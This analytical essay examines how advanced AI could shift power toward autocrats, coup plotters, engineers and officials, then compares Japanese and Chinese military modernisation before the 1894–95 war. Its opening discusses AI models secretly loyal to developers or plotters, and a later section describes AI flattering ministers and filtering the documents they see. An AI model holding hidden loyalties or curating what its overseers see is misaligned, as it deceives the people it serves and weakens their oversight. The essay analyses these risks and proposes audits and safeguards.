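An AI model could be secretly loyal to someone other than the state it is meant to serve. This can be a danger with domestic models as well as foreign ones, because a domestic model's developers might want it to serve them or another plotter. A plotter who needs a thousand human accomplices has to persuade each of them, and any one could go to the police. But every copy of a model has the same loyalties, so a single secret change could affect them all.

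A small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or computer security. Courts, legislators and rival agencies would struggle to understand what the group was doing, let alone stop it.

The remedies are also institutional. Governments can require AI in public service to obey the law rather than an individual, let independent auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and give several branches of the state comparable AI. The last remedy conflicts with the safety measure of restricting a model such as Mythos 5 to approved users, which keeps it away from criminals but also lets a few officials and executives decide who has the strongest AI.

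The evidence for the three factors is uneven. The experiments on hidden goals show that a secret loyalty is technically possible. Unequal access within a country already exists, as the restrictions on Mythos showed. But the claim that AI could replace enough people for a coup to succeed is a forecast, and so is the claim that armed forces would deploy AI without legal limits.

### Why dissent is hard to predict

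*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI helps autocrats less than many people fear. A system that predicts dissent needs a threshold of suspicion above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government. If it is high, the police miss real opponents. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

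Suppose ten people out of a million are threats to the government, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If each case takes an officer one working day to check, the list will keep more than forty officers busy for a year. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 1,000 but miss half of the threats.

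More processing power could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount can. A second test that was also 99% accurate would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch nearly all the threats, if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Advanced AI might provide such a test by reading everything each flagged person had written, which no police force has enough analysts to do.

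The argument that the state's data is misleading is harder to answer. People who know the state is watching use coded language, leave their phones at home or pretend to be loyal. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Two tests trained on the same misleading records would tend to be wrong about the same people.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study of Chinese censorship, which found that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, and that it performs even worse in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think. More recently, Lopez reports in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* that the Chinese models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. This gap will probably close, because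 the state is collecting more data in minority languages.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case shows that digital control can provoke people, but it is weak evidence about how well AI identifies opponents. During the pandemic, a Chinese app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The codes were not meant to predict dissent, and the problem in Henan was deliberate abuse, not a statistical error. Anger at such controls helped cause the nationwide White Paper protests that November. The government soon lifted most restrictions, but it also detained some protesters and stayed in power.

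Defenders of Amodei's view can also reply that a ruler does not need to predict dissent if punishing it afterwards frightens enough people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming someone's identity when the police already have a suspect. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old Russian girl who wrote the opposition leader Navalny's name on a bus stop in a district the police were monitoring. A court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. A pensioner whom the police identified from surveillance footage got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings.

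People can fear surveillance more than the state's real ability to watch them justifies. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* adds that surveillance makes organising harder but does not remove grievances such as unpaid wages or demolished homes.

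### Seeing dissent and enforcing obedience

Even with perfect surveillance, a state would need people to make arrests. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argues that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran is the clearest example. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived because armed men, including foreign militias, were willing to fire live ammunition, and they may have killed more than 30,000 people.

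Amodei's defenders would answer that AI could end a ruler's dependence on gunmen, first by watching them and later by replacing them with armed machines. The evidence from Iran therefore supports Lian's view of the present, but it doesn't show what would happen if machines did the shooting. At the end of 2026, AI can do much of a censor's or analyst's work, while riot control and arrests still take a lot of people.

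Replacing the gunmen with AI would also make the ruler more dependent on engineers. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' sometimes disloyal bodyguards. During a revolt, the engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the system flags. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

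Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise argue that even AGI does not guarantee a bureaucracy without humans. This weakens the strongest version of Amodei's claim, but a ruler who depends on fifty well-paid engineers may still be much safer than one who depends on fifty thousand soldiers. Fifty people are easier to watch and bribe, and fewer of them have relatives among any protesters, but fewer of them are needed to organise a betrayal.

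### Officials between the ruler and the record

The people who run a government's AI could take over much of a ruler's power without planning a coup. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern. A ruler can keep that right but lose the capacity to govern to whoever selects the evidence, drafts the decisions and defines success.

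Niu draws on three episodes in Chinese history. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and prosecuted the officials who contradicted him. After that, nobody dared tell the emperor the truth. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gained power by choosing which reports arrived first. A Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all authority himself. The paperwork was more than one man could handle, so secretaries began attaching a proposed answer to each document, and emperors usually approved it.

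The same AI system may flatter the person it serves, choose which documents that person sees, and write the drafts they sign. Suppose a minister receives 100 drafts a day and needs an hour to check the evidence behind each. In an eight-hour day, the minister could check eight and would have to sign or reject the other 92 without checking them. An official who controls the system's settings would then have more influence over those 92 decisions than the minister.

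Niu also tests whether digital government makes AI failures less visible, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The number of incidents per person did not change detectably. With only ten countries, the main estimate is imprecise, and Niu acknowledges that the data cannot show whether these governments hide failures or have fewer of them. The database also includes private companies' failures, so the test is weak evidence on whether ministers are losing power to officials.

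The Australian Robodebt scheme is closer to Niu's argument. An automated system sent welfare recipients debt notices and left them to prove the notices wrong, and the full injustice was exposed only by a Royal Commission. Robodebt used a simple calculation, but advanced AI could make the trap worse by writing more convincing drafts, or it could help rulers escape it. A Ming emperor could not read every document, but a ruler with advanced AI could have a second system, under separate control, read them all and report what the first had left out.

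Niu similarly recommends that systems record which evidence they excluded, that important decisions require a delay and a written reason, that independent staff judge safety, and that every draft come with a counter-argument. A secure ruler might welcome these measures, but officials who benefit from controlling the draft would have reason to resist them, much as Chinese officials resisted Zero Trust.

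### Who else can use the AI

How much a ruler gains from AI also depends on what citizens can use and who controls the supply.

| Who has advanced AI | Elections | Repression | Coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments but not citizens | Incumbents gain (mostly conjecture) | Cheaper and wider (some evidence) | Harder for outsiders, easier for rulers and their engineers (conjecture) |
| Governments and citizens | Challengers organise more easily (evidence mostly from older technology) | Harder to hide, but governments keep an advantage (some evidence) | Harder to prepare in secret (conjecture) |
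| Both, but one foreign government controls access | The supplier could favour one side (conjecture) | Depends on the supplier's rules (evidence that it can cut off access) | Less risk from insiders, more from abroad (conjecture) |

When a government has advanced AI and its citizens don't, it can use surveillance to weaken the opposition long before an election. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites mapping that shows cameras clustered where opposition parties organise rather than where ordinary crime is highest. Nobody has measured how many votes the opposition loses as a result. An opposition without AI would also find it harder to expose a misleading use of it. Na Kyung-won exposed one in South Korea by putting the president's question to the same model.

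*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that scores also rose in democracies such as the United States and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor, partly because cheaper models give weaker states access to these tools. But the score also covers internet shutdowns, which don't require AI. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six systems in democracies and autocracies, which examined how AI can widen the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is responsible. The researchers chose systems that already caused concern, so the study cannot show how common such effects are.

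A government with a monopoly on AI would probably be safer from outside plotters, because it could spot them sooner. The monopoly would also make it easier for an elected leader to stay in power illegally, since courts and journalists would have no comparable tools.

According to Feldstein and Joshi, the exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped Hungarian voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters using smartphones and social media forced leaders from office. These cases show that communication technology can help citizens remove leaders, but they don't show that advanced AI played an important part. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* reports that activists are now learning to use AI agents.

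More access to AI does not always improve democracy. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws and mobilising supporters. The same tools could flood campaigns with synthetic content and leave less room for deliberation.

Even with equal access to models, citizens would be at a disadvantage against a repressive government, which also has police, cameras and official records. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that activists lack good options, because the most capable American models require them to send sensitive data to a company's servers, while many open models come from firms in authoritarian countries and are hard to check for hidden constraints. Forethought sees a danger of coups when access to AI is exclusive. Wide access would remove much of that danger, since judges, journalists and rival officials could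 use AI to look for signs of a plot, but plotters would have AI too, so the net effect is uncertain.

A foreign government that controls access to a model could affect who holds power inside another state. In June 2026 the American order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for both ministries and dissidents. A similar order shortly before an election could hurt whichever side relied more on the model, even if the supplier did not intend it. A supplier could also influence politics by deciding what its models will discuss. Global Voices notes that Chinese models will not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, and that Russia's Sberbank offers poorer countries models that respect "local values". Neither fact shows that a foreign model has changed an election.

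An AI supplier could restrain repression by refusing to serve a police force, or assist it by selling surveillance tools and denying AI to activists. The supplier's choice would depend on its own interests, so citizens would have a new source of protection that they couldn't rely on or control by voting.

Gunitsky thinks that renting AI may make a palace coup less likely. Rulers have long hired foreign guards, such as the Byzantine emperors' Varangians, because foreigners have no local base and no relatives in a rival faction. American companies will operate the large data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, so the engineers there might have little reason to help a rival prince. But unlike the Varangians, who had no other protector, these companies answer to the American government, which could withdraw the AI during a crisis if it wanted a different ruler in Abu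 Dhabi. The more the state relied on the AI, the less the ruler could do in response.

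## Equal access with unequal use: a worked dispute and the case of Japan and China

Rulers who fear their own officers may keep AI out of the army even when they can get every model they want. A rival that uses AI in its army will then pull ahead, and the gap can cause a war just as unequal access can.

### One dispute, four cases

In the five-period dispute, B attacks at once if it thinks its chance of winning will fall from 50% to below 37.5%. Attacking at once has an expected value of 230. The table applies the 37.5% threshold to four cases.

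| Who has AI, and how they use it | B's later chance of winning | Most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have it and follow its advice | 50% | 280 | Peace |
| Only A has it, and A follows its advice | 10% | 120 | War |
| Both have it, but B's rulers refuse to reform the army | 30% | 200 | War |
| Only A has it, but A's rulers ignore most of its advice | 42% | 248 | Peace |

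In the case where B's rulers refuse army reform, both states have the same models. B's AI advises the rulers to promote officers on merit and let field commanders act without asking the palace. Such an army could match A's, but it could also overthrow the rulers, so they use AI only for supplies and repairs. In the case where A's rulers ignore most of the advice, only A has the models, but it fights much as it did before. Someone who looked only at access would wrongly expect peace in the case where it is equal and war in the case where it is not.

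The odds are illustrative and all follow one rule. B's chance falls by 40 percentage points if A gets the full military benefit of AI and B gets none, and by proportionally less if the difference is smaller. Without army reform, B gets half the benefit while A gets all of it, so B's chance falls by 20 points. If A gets only a fifth of the benefit and B gets none, B's chance falls by 8 points.

Some of these results depend less on the chosen values than others. If both states use AI fully, they stay at peace however powerful AI is. They also stay at peace if A gets only a fifth of the benefit, since B then loses at most 10 points. If A alone has AI and uses it fully, B fights as long as the full benefit is worth more than 12.5 points. The least certain result is war despite equal access, which requires a full benefit of more than 25 points. Even at 40 points, B would wait if a stronger bargaining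 position lowered its threshold to 27.5%.

Peace with unequal access also depends on what B expects A's rulers to do next. If they began to follow all of their AI's advice, B's chance of winning would be 10% instead of 42%. B would attack now if it thought this change was more than about 14% likely, so a state that neglects its AI can still alarm its rivals.

### If B's rulers care more about office

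These calculations assume that B's rulers want territory. But rulers who reject army reform to keep their jobs would also consider how a war would affect those jobs. Suppose reform carries a 40% risk of a coup. A war carries a 50% risk of defeat, and half of defeated rulers lose office, so fighting carries a 25% risk of losing office. If giving up territory peacefully carries only a 10% risk, rulers who care only about staying in office will give it up, and B will decline without a war. If giving up territory would enrage the public and raise that risk to 35%, they will fight.

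Most rulers probably care about both territory and staying in office. In the country that tolerates concessions, fighting gains B's rulers 30 in territory (230 instead of 200) but adds 15 percentage points to their risk of losing office. They fight only if office is worth less to them than 200, which is two periods' yield from the whole territory.

A foreign threat might instead persuade them to reform. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a serious threat can make a strong army more loyal, because officers who seize power must then face the foreign enemy. For example, a general might have a payoff of 60 if he stays loyal and 100 if he rules. A coup would succeed 75% of the time and reduce his payoff by 10, and he would keep his gains only if the army then defeated the enemy.

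If the army would beat the enemy 90% of the time, loyalty is worth 54 to him and a coup 57.5, so he rebels. If it would win only half the time, loyalty is worth 30 and a coup 27.5, so he stays loyal. B's reformed army would face the second kind of enemy, so B's rulers could reform safely.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the danger of a coup returns when officers know more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy builds a strong army, and generals who know the threat is smaller can use that army for a coup. An AI advisor that gave the ruler an independent estimate of the threat could reduce this danger. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine gives a different reason for rulers to fear a competent army. Such an army can often survive regime change, so it has little motive to save the ruler from an uprising.

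Reform also has to work in time. If reform restored B's chance of winning to 50% one period late, B would get 230 by waiting, the same as it expects from fighting. If reform came two periods late, B would fight. A would also have a reason to strike before the reform took effect. In the second period, A would have a 70% chance of winning and would expect 260 from war, but it would get at most 230 by waiting if B later bargained hard.

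### What Japan and China bought

Japan and China in the late nineteenth century are a fairly close example of equal access with unequal use. European companies sold warships and guns to both, and foreign engineers and instructors worked in both. War on the Rocks describes an arms race that began after Japan sent a naval expedition to Taiwan in 1874.

China was ahead at first, as Elman (2004) shows in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China’s Self-Strengthening Reforms*. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai built a warship with 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. Japan's Yokosuka yard did not finish its largest wooden warships until 1887–88, and they had less power and only 12 guns each. China sent naval graduates to study in Britain and France from 1877, and it bought two ironclads that were better than any ship Japan had. By 1890 it had armoured battleships, cruisers, shipyards and naval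 academies, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*.

Japan then modernised faster. French engineers designed new steel and iron warships for Yokosuka in 1889, and a British shipyard built the *Yoshino*, which reached 23 knots in trials in 1893. China still had about 65 large ships in 1894, compared with Japan's 32 warships.

*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) describes how the two governments differed much more in how far they changed their institutions. After a civil war in 1868, Japan's new government turned some 260 local lords' domains into prefectures. Within a few years it also introduced a new currency, a land tax, public schooling and conscription. China's Self-Strengthening Movement (1861–1895) built arsenals, shipyards, telegraph lines and technical schools but left most older institutions in place. Students at the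 Jiangnan Arsenal's school still practised essays for the civil service examination, which offered a more prestigious career than engineering. Adoption-capacity theory would predict this pattern, since an institution can buy a ship more easily than it can change how it trains and promotes people.

### Who resisted

In China, conservative officials called reformers traitors. Ordinary people feared that railways and telegraphs would put porters and pedlars out of work and cause disputes over land. The country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest. Chiculture adds that the faction around the Empress Dowager Cixi, which held most of the power at court, opposed fundamental change.

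The court also had reason to fear its own reformers. To defeat the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, it had let provincial officials raise armies and collect new taxes. The same officials led much of the modernisation, and the court tacitly encouraged scholars to criticise them to keep them from becoming too powerful. In 1870 it failed to defend Zeng Guofan, one of the most important of these officials, when conservatives accused him of appeasing the West.

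Resistance in Japan was violent too. Samurai rebelled after losing their stipends and their right to carry swords, and peasants revolted against the land tax, schools and conscription. In some prefectures, a rumour spread that the telegraph carried people's blood to foreigners. The government executed many ringleaders and crushed the last samurai uprising, the Satsuma Rebellion, in 1877. But it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of land value and reduced its goal for compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

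Japan's previous rulers had found reform as dangerous as the Qing court feared it would be. In 1866–67 the shogun, the country's military ruler, planned to centralise power. Koyama and colleagues cite the view that this hastened the civil war, because two powerful domains, Satsuma and Choshu, feared they would lose their chance if they didn't act quickly. Their reasoning resembles B's reason for attacking before A grows stronger. The new rulers who carried out the larger reforms had just won power, so they probably had less to lose by breaking up the old system.

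### The war of 1894–95

When China and Japan went to war over Korea in July 1894, most Westerners expected China to have the advantage, according to *Military Education in China, 1842-1895*. China's Northern Fleet was about as strong as the entire Japanese navy, but it fought largely alone. China had four separate fleets, and officers in the south mostly kept their ships out of the war.

Elman calls this revenge for 1884, when Li Hongzhang kept the Northern Fleet, which he controlled, out of a battle with France at Fuzhou. Nine of the eleven Chinese ships there sank, according to The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023). China had more than fifty modern warships at the time.

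The Northern Fleet met the Japanese at the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894, with twelve ships on each side. The Chinese ships had better armour and could fire a heavier single salvo. The Japanese ships were faster, and their quick-firing guns could fire three times the weight of metal in the same time. About 15% of Japanese shots hit, compared with 10% of Chinese shots. At those rates, the Japanese would put roughly 4.5 times as much metal on target. Some Chinese shells contained cement instead of explosives, probably because of corruption in Li's supply system.

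China could have had more quick-firing guns, since the Jiangnan Arsenal was already making them in small numbers. The army's defeats had even less to do with access. Elman cites *Testing the Self-Strengthening* (Fung, 1996), which found that Chinese troops were well equipped early in the war, but the Japanese had better training and larger numbers at the major battles. Japan won on land and at sea. The peace treaty of April 1895 gave it Taiwan and a large payment, and China lost its influence over Korea.

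### How much the rulers' choices explain

Beijing Review (2014), a Chinese state magazine, blames the defeat on modernising technology without changing institutions. A review of Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* points out that policymakers across Asia, including Li, wanted to develop their countries too. A lack of interest in development is therefore not a good explanation for the defeat.

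China's shipyard at Fuzhou was supposed to get 600,000 taels of silver a year from customs, but it received less than half of that in the 1890s. Chiculture reports that Cixi diverted naval funds to rebuild the Summer Palace. Elman agrees that the navy was short of money but says the palace did not use up the treasury. Japan's central government could collect money more easily, and from 1876 it made prefectures hand over their surpluses. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) found that Japan had higher taxes and more public services than China even before 1850. China's financial weakness therefore began before the choices its rulers made after 1860.

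The Taiping Rebellion left provinces with their own armies and revenue. This helps explain why China had separate fleets and why the court distrusted the people who ran them. Japan's new government also faced revolts, but it had already built a central state that could defeat them.

**Size and foreign pressure.** Koyama and colleagues combine these two explanations in a model in which a state's military strength declines with distance from its base. Suppose it takes 10 units of strength to stop an invader at a border, strength falls by one unit every 100 kilometres, and an army costs the square of its strength at its base. A country 400 kilometres across with threats on both sides needs a central army of 12 units, which costs 144. Two armies based at the borders would cost 200. In a country 2,000 kilometres across, a central army needs 20 units and costs 400, while two border armies still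 cost 200.

The arrival of Western powers therefore gave Japan a reason to centralise and China a reason to give its provinces more power. China faced Russia by land as well as European navies by sea, and in 1874 its leaders argued over which threat to prepare for first. Regional forces near the borders also left much of the interior with little government, which made national reforms more expensive. The model does not predict whether a particular reform will succeed, and Koyama and colleagues do not offer it as a universal explanation. But if they are right, the rulers' attitudes to reform resulted partly from their countries' size and situation, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of those attitudes.

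Changes within China are better evidence that choices mattered. The country was no smaller after 1895, yet its leaders began to consider overhauling its institutions, and in the early 1900s the court announced reforms like Japan's. Foreign pressure had also increased by then, so this evidence is not conclusive either. The court's earlier fears turned out to be reasonable, since the provincial assemblies its reforms created helped to overthrow the dynasty in 1911–12.

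The outcome of one war is also weak evidence of how good each side's chances were. If someone had thought it equally likely that China had a 50% chance of winning and that poor organisation had cut its chance to 20%, the defeat should raise their confidence in the second view only from 50% to 62%. The fleets that stayed away and the shells full of cement are stronger evidence of poor organisation than the defeat. Elman argues that the defeat led people to judge China's earlier reforms too harshly, and The China Project calls the simple contrast between an eager Japan and a stubborn China a myth.

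The case of Japan and China therefore supports the claim that states with similar access can end up with very different military power, but not the prediction that the state falling behind will attack. Japan, the rising power, struck first in 1894. China had a better opportunity in 1874, when foreign observers thought its ships could handle the Japanese expedition to Taiwan. Shen Baozhen, who ran the Fuzhou yard, agreed to settle the crisis with a payment, partly because he wrongly believed that Japan had two ironclads. An accurate advisor would have corrected him and might have made war more likely.
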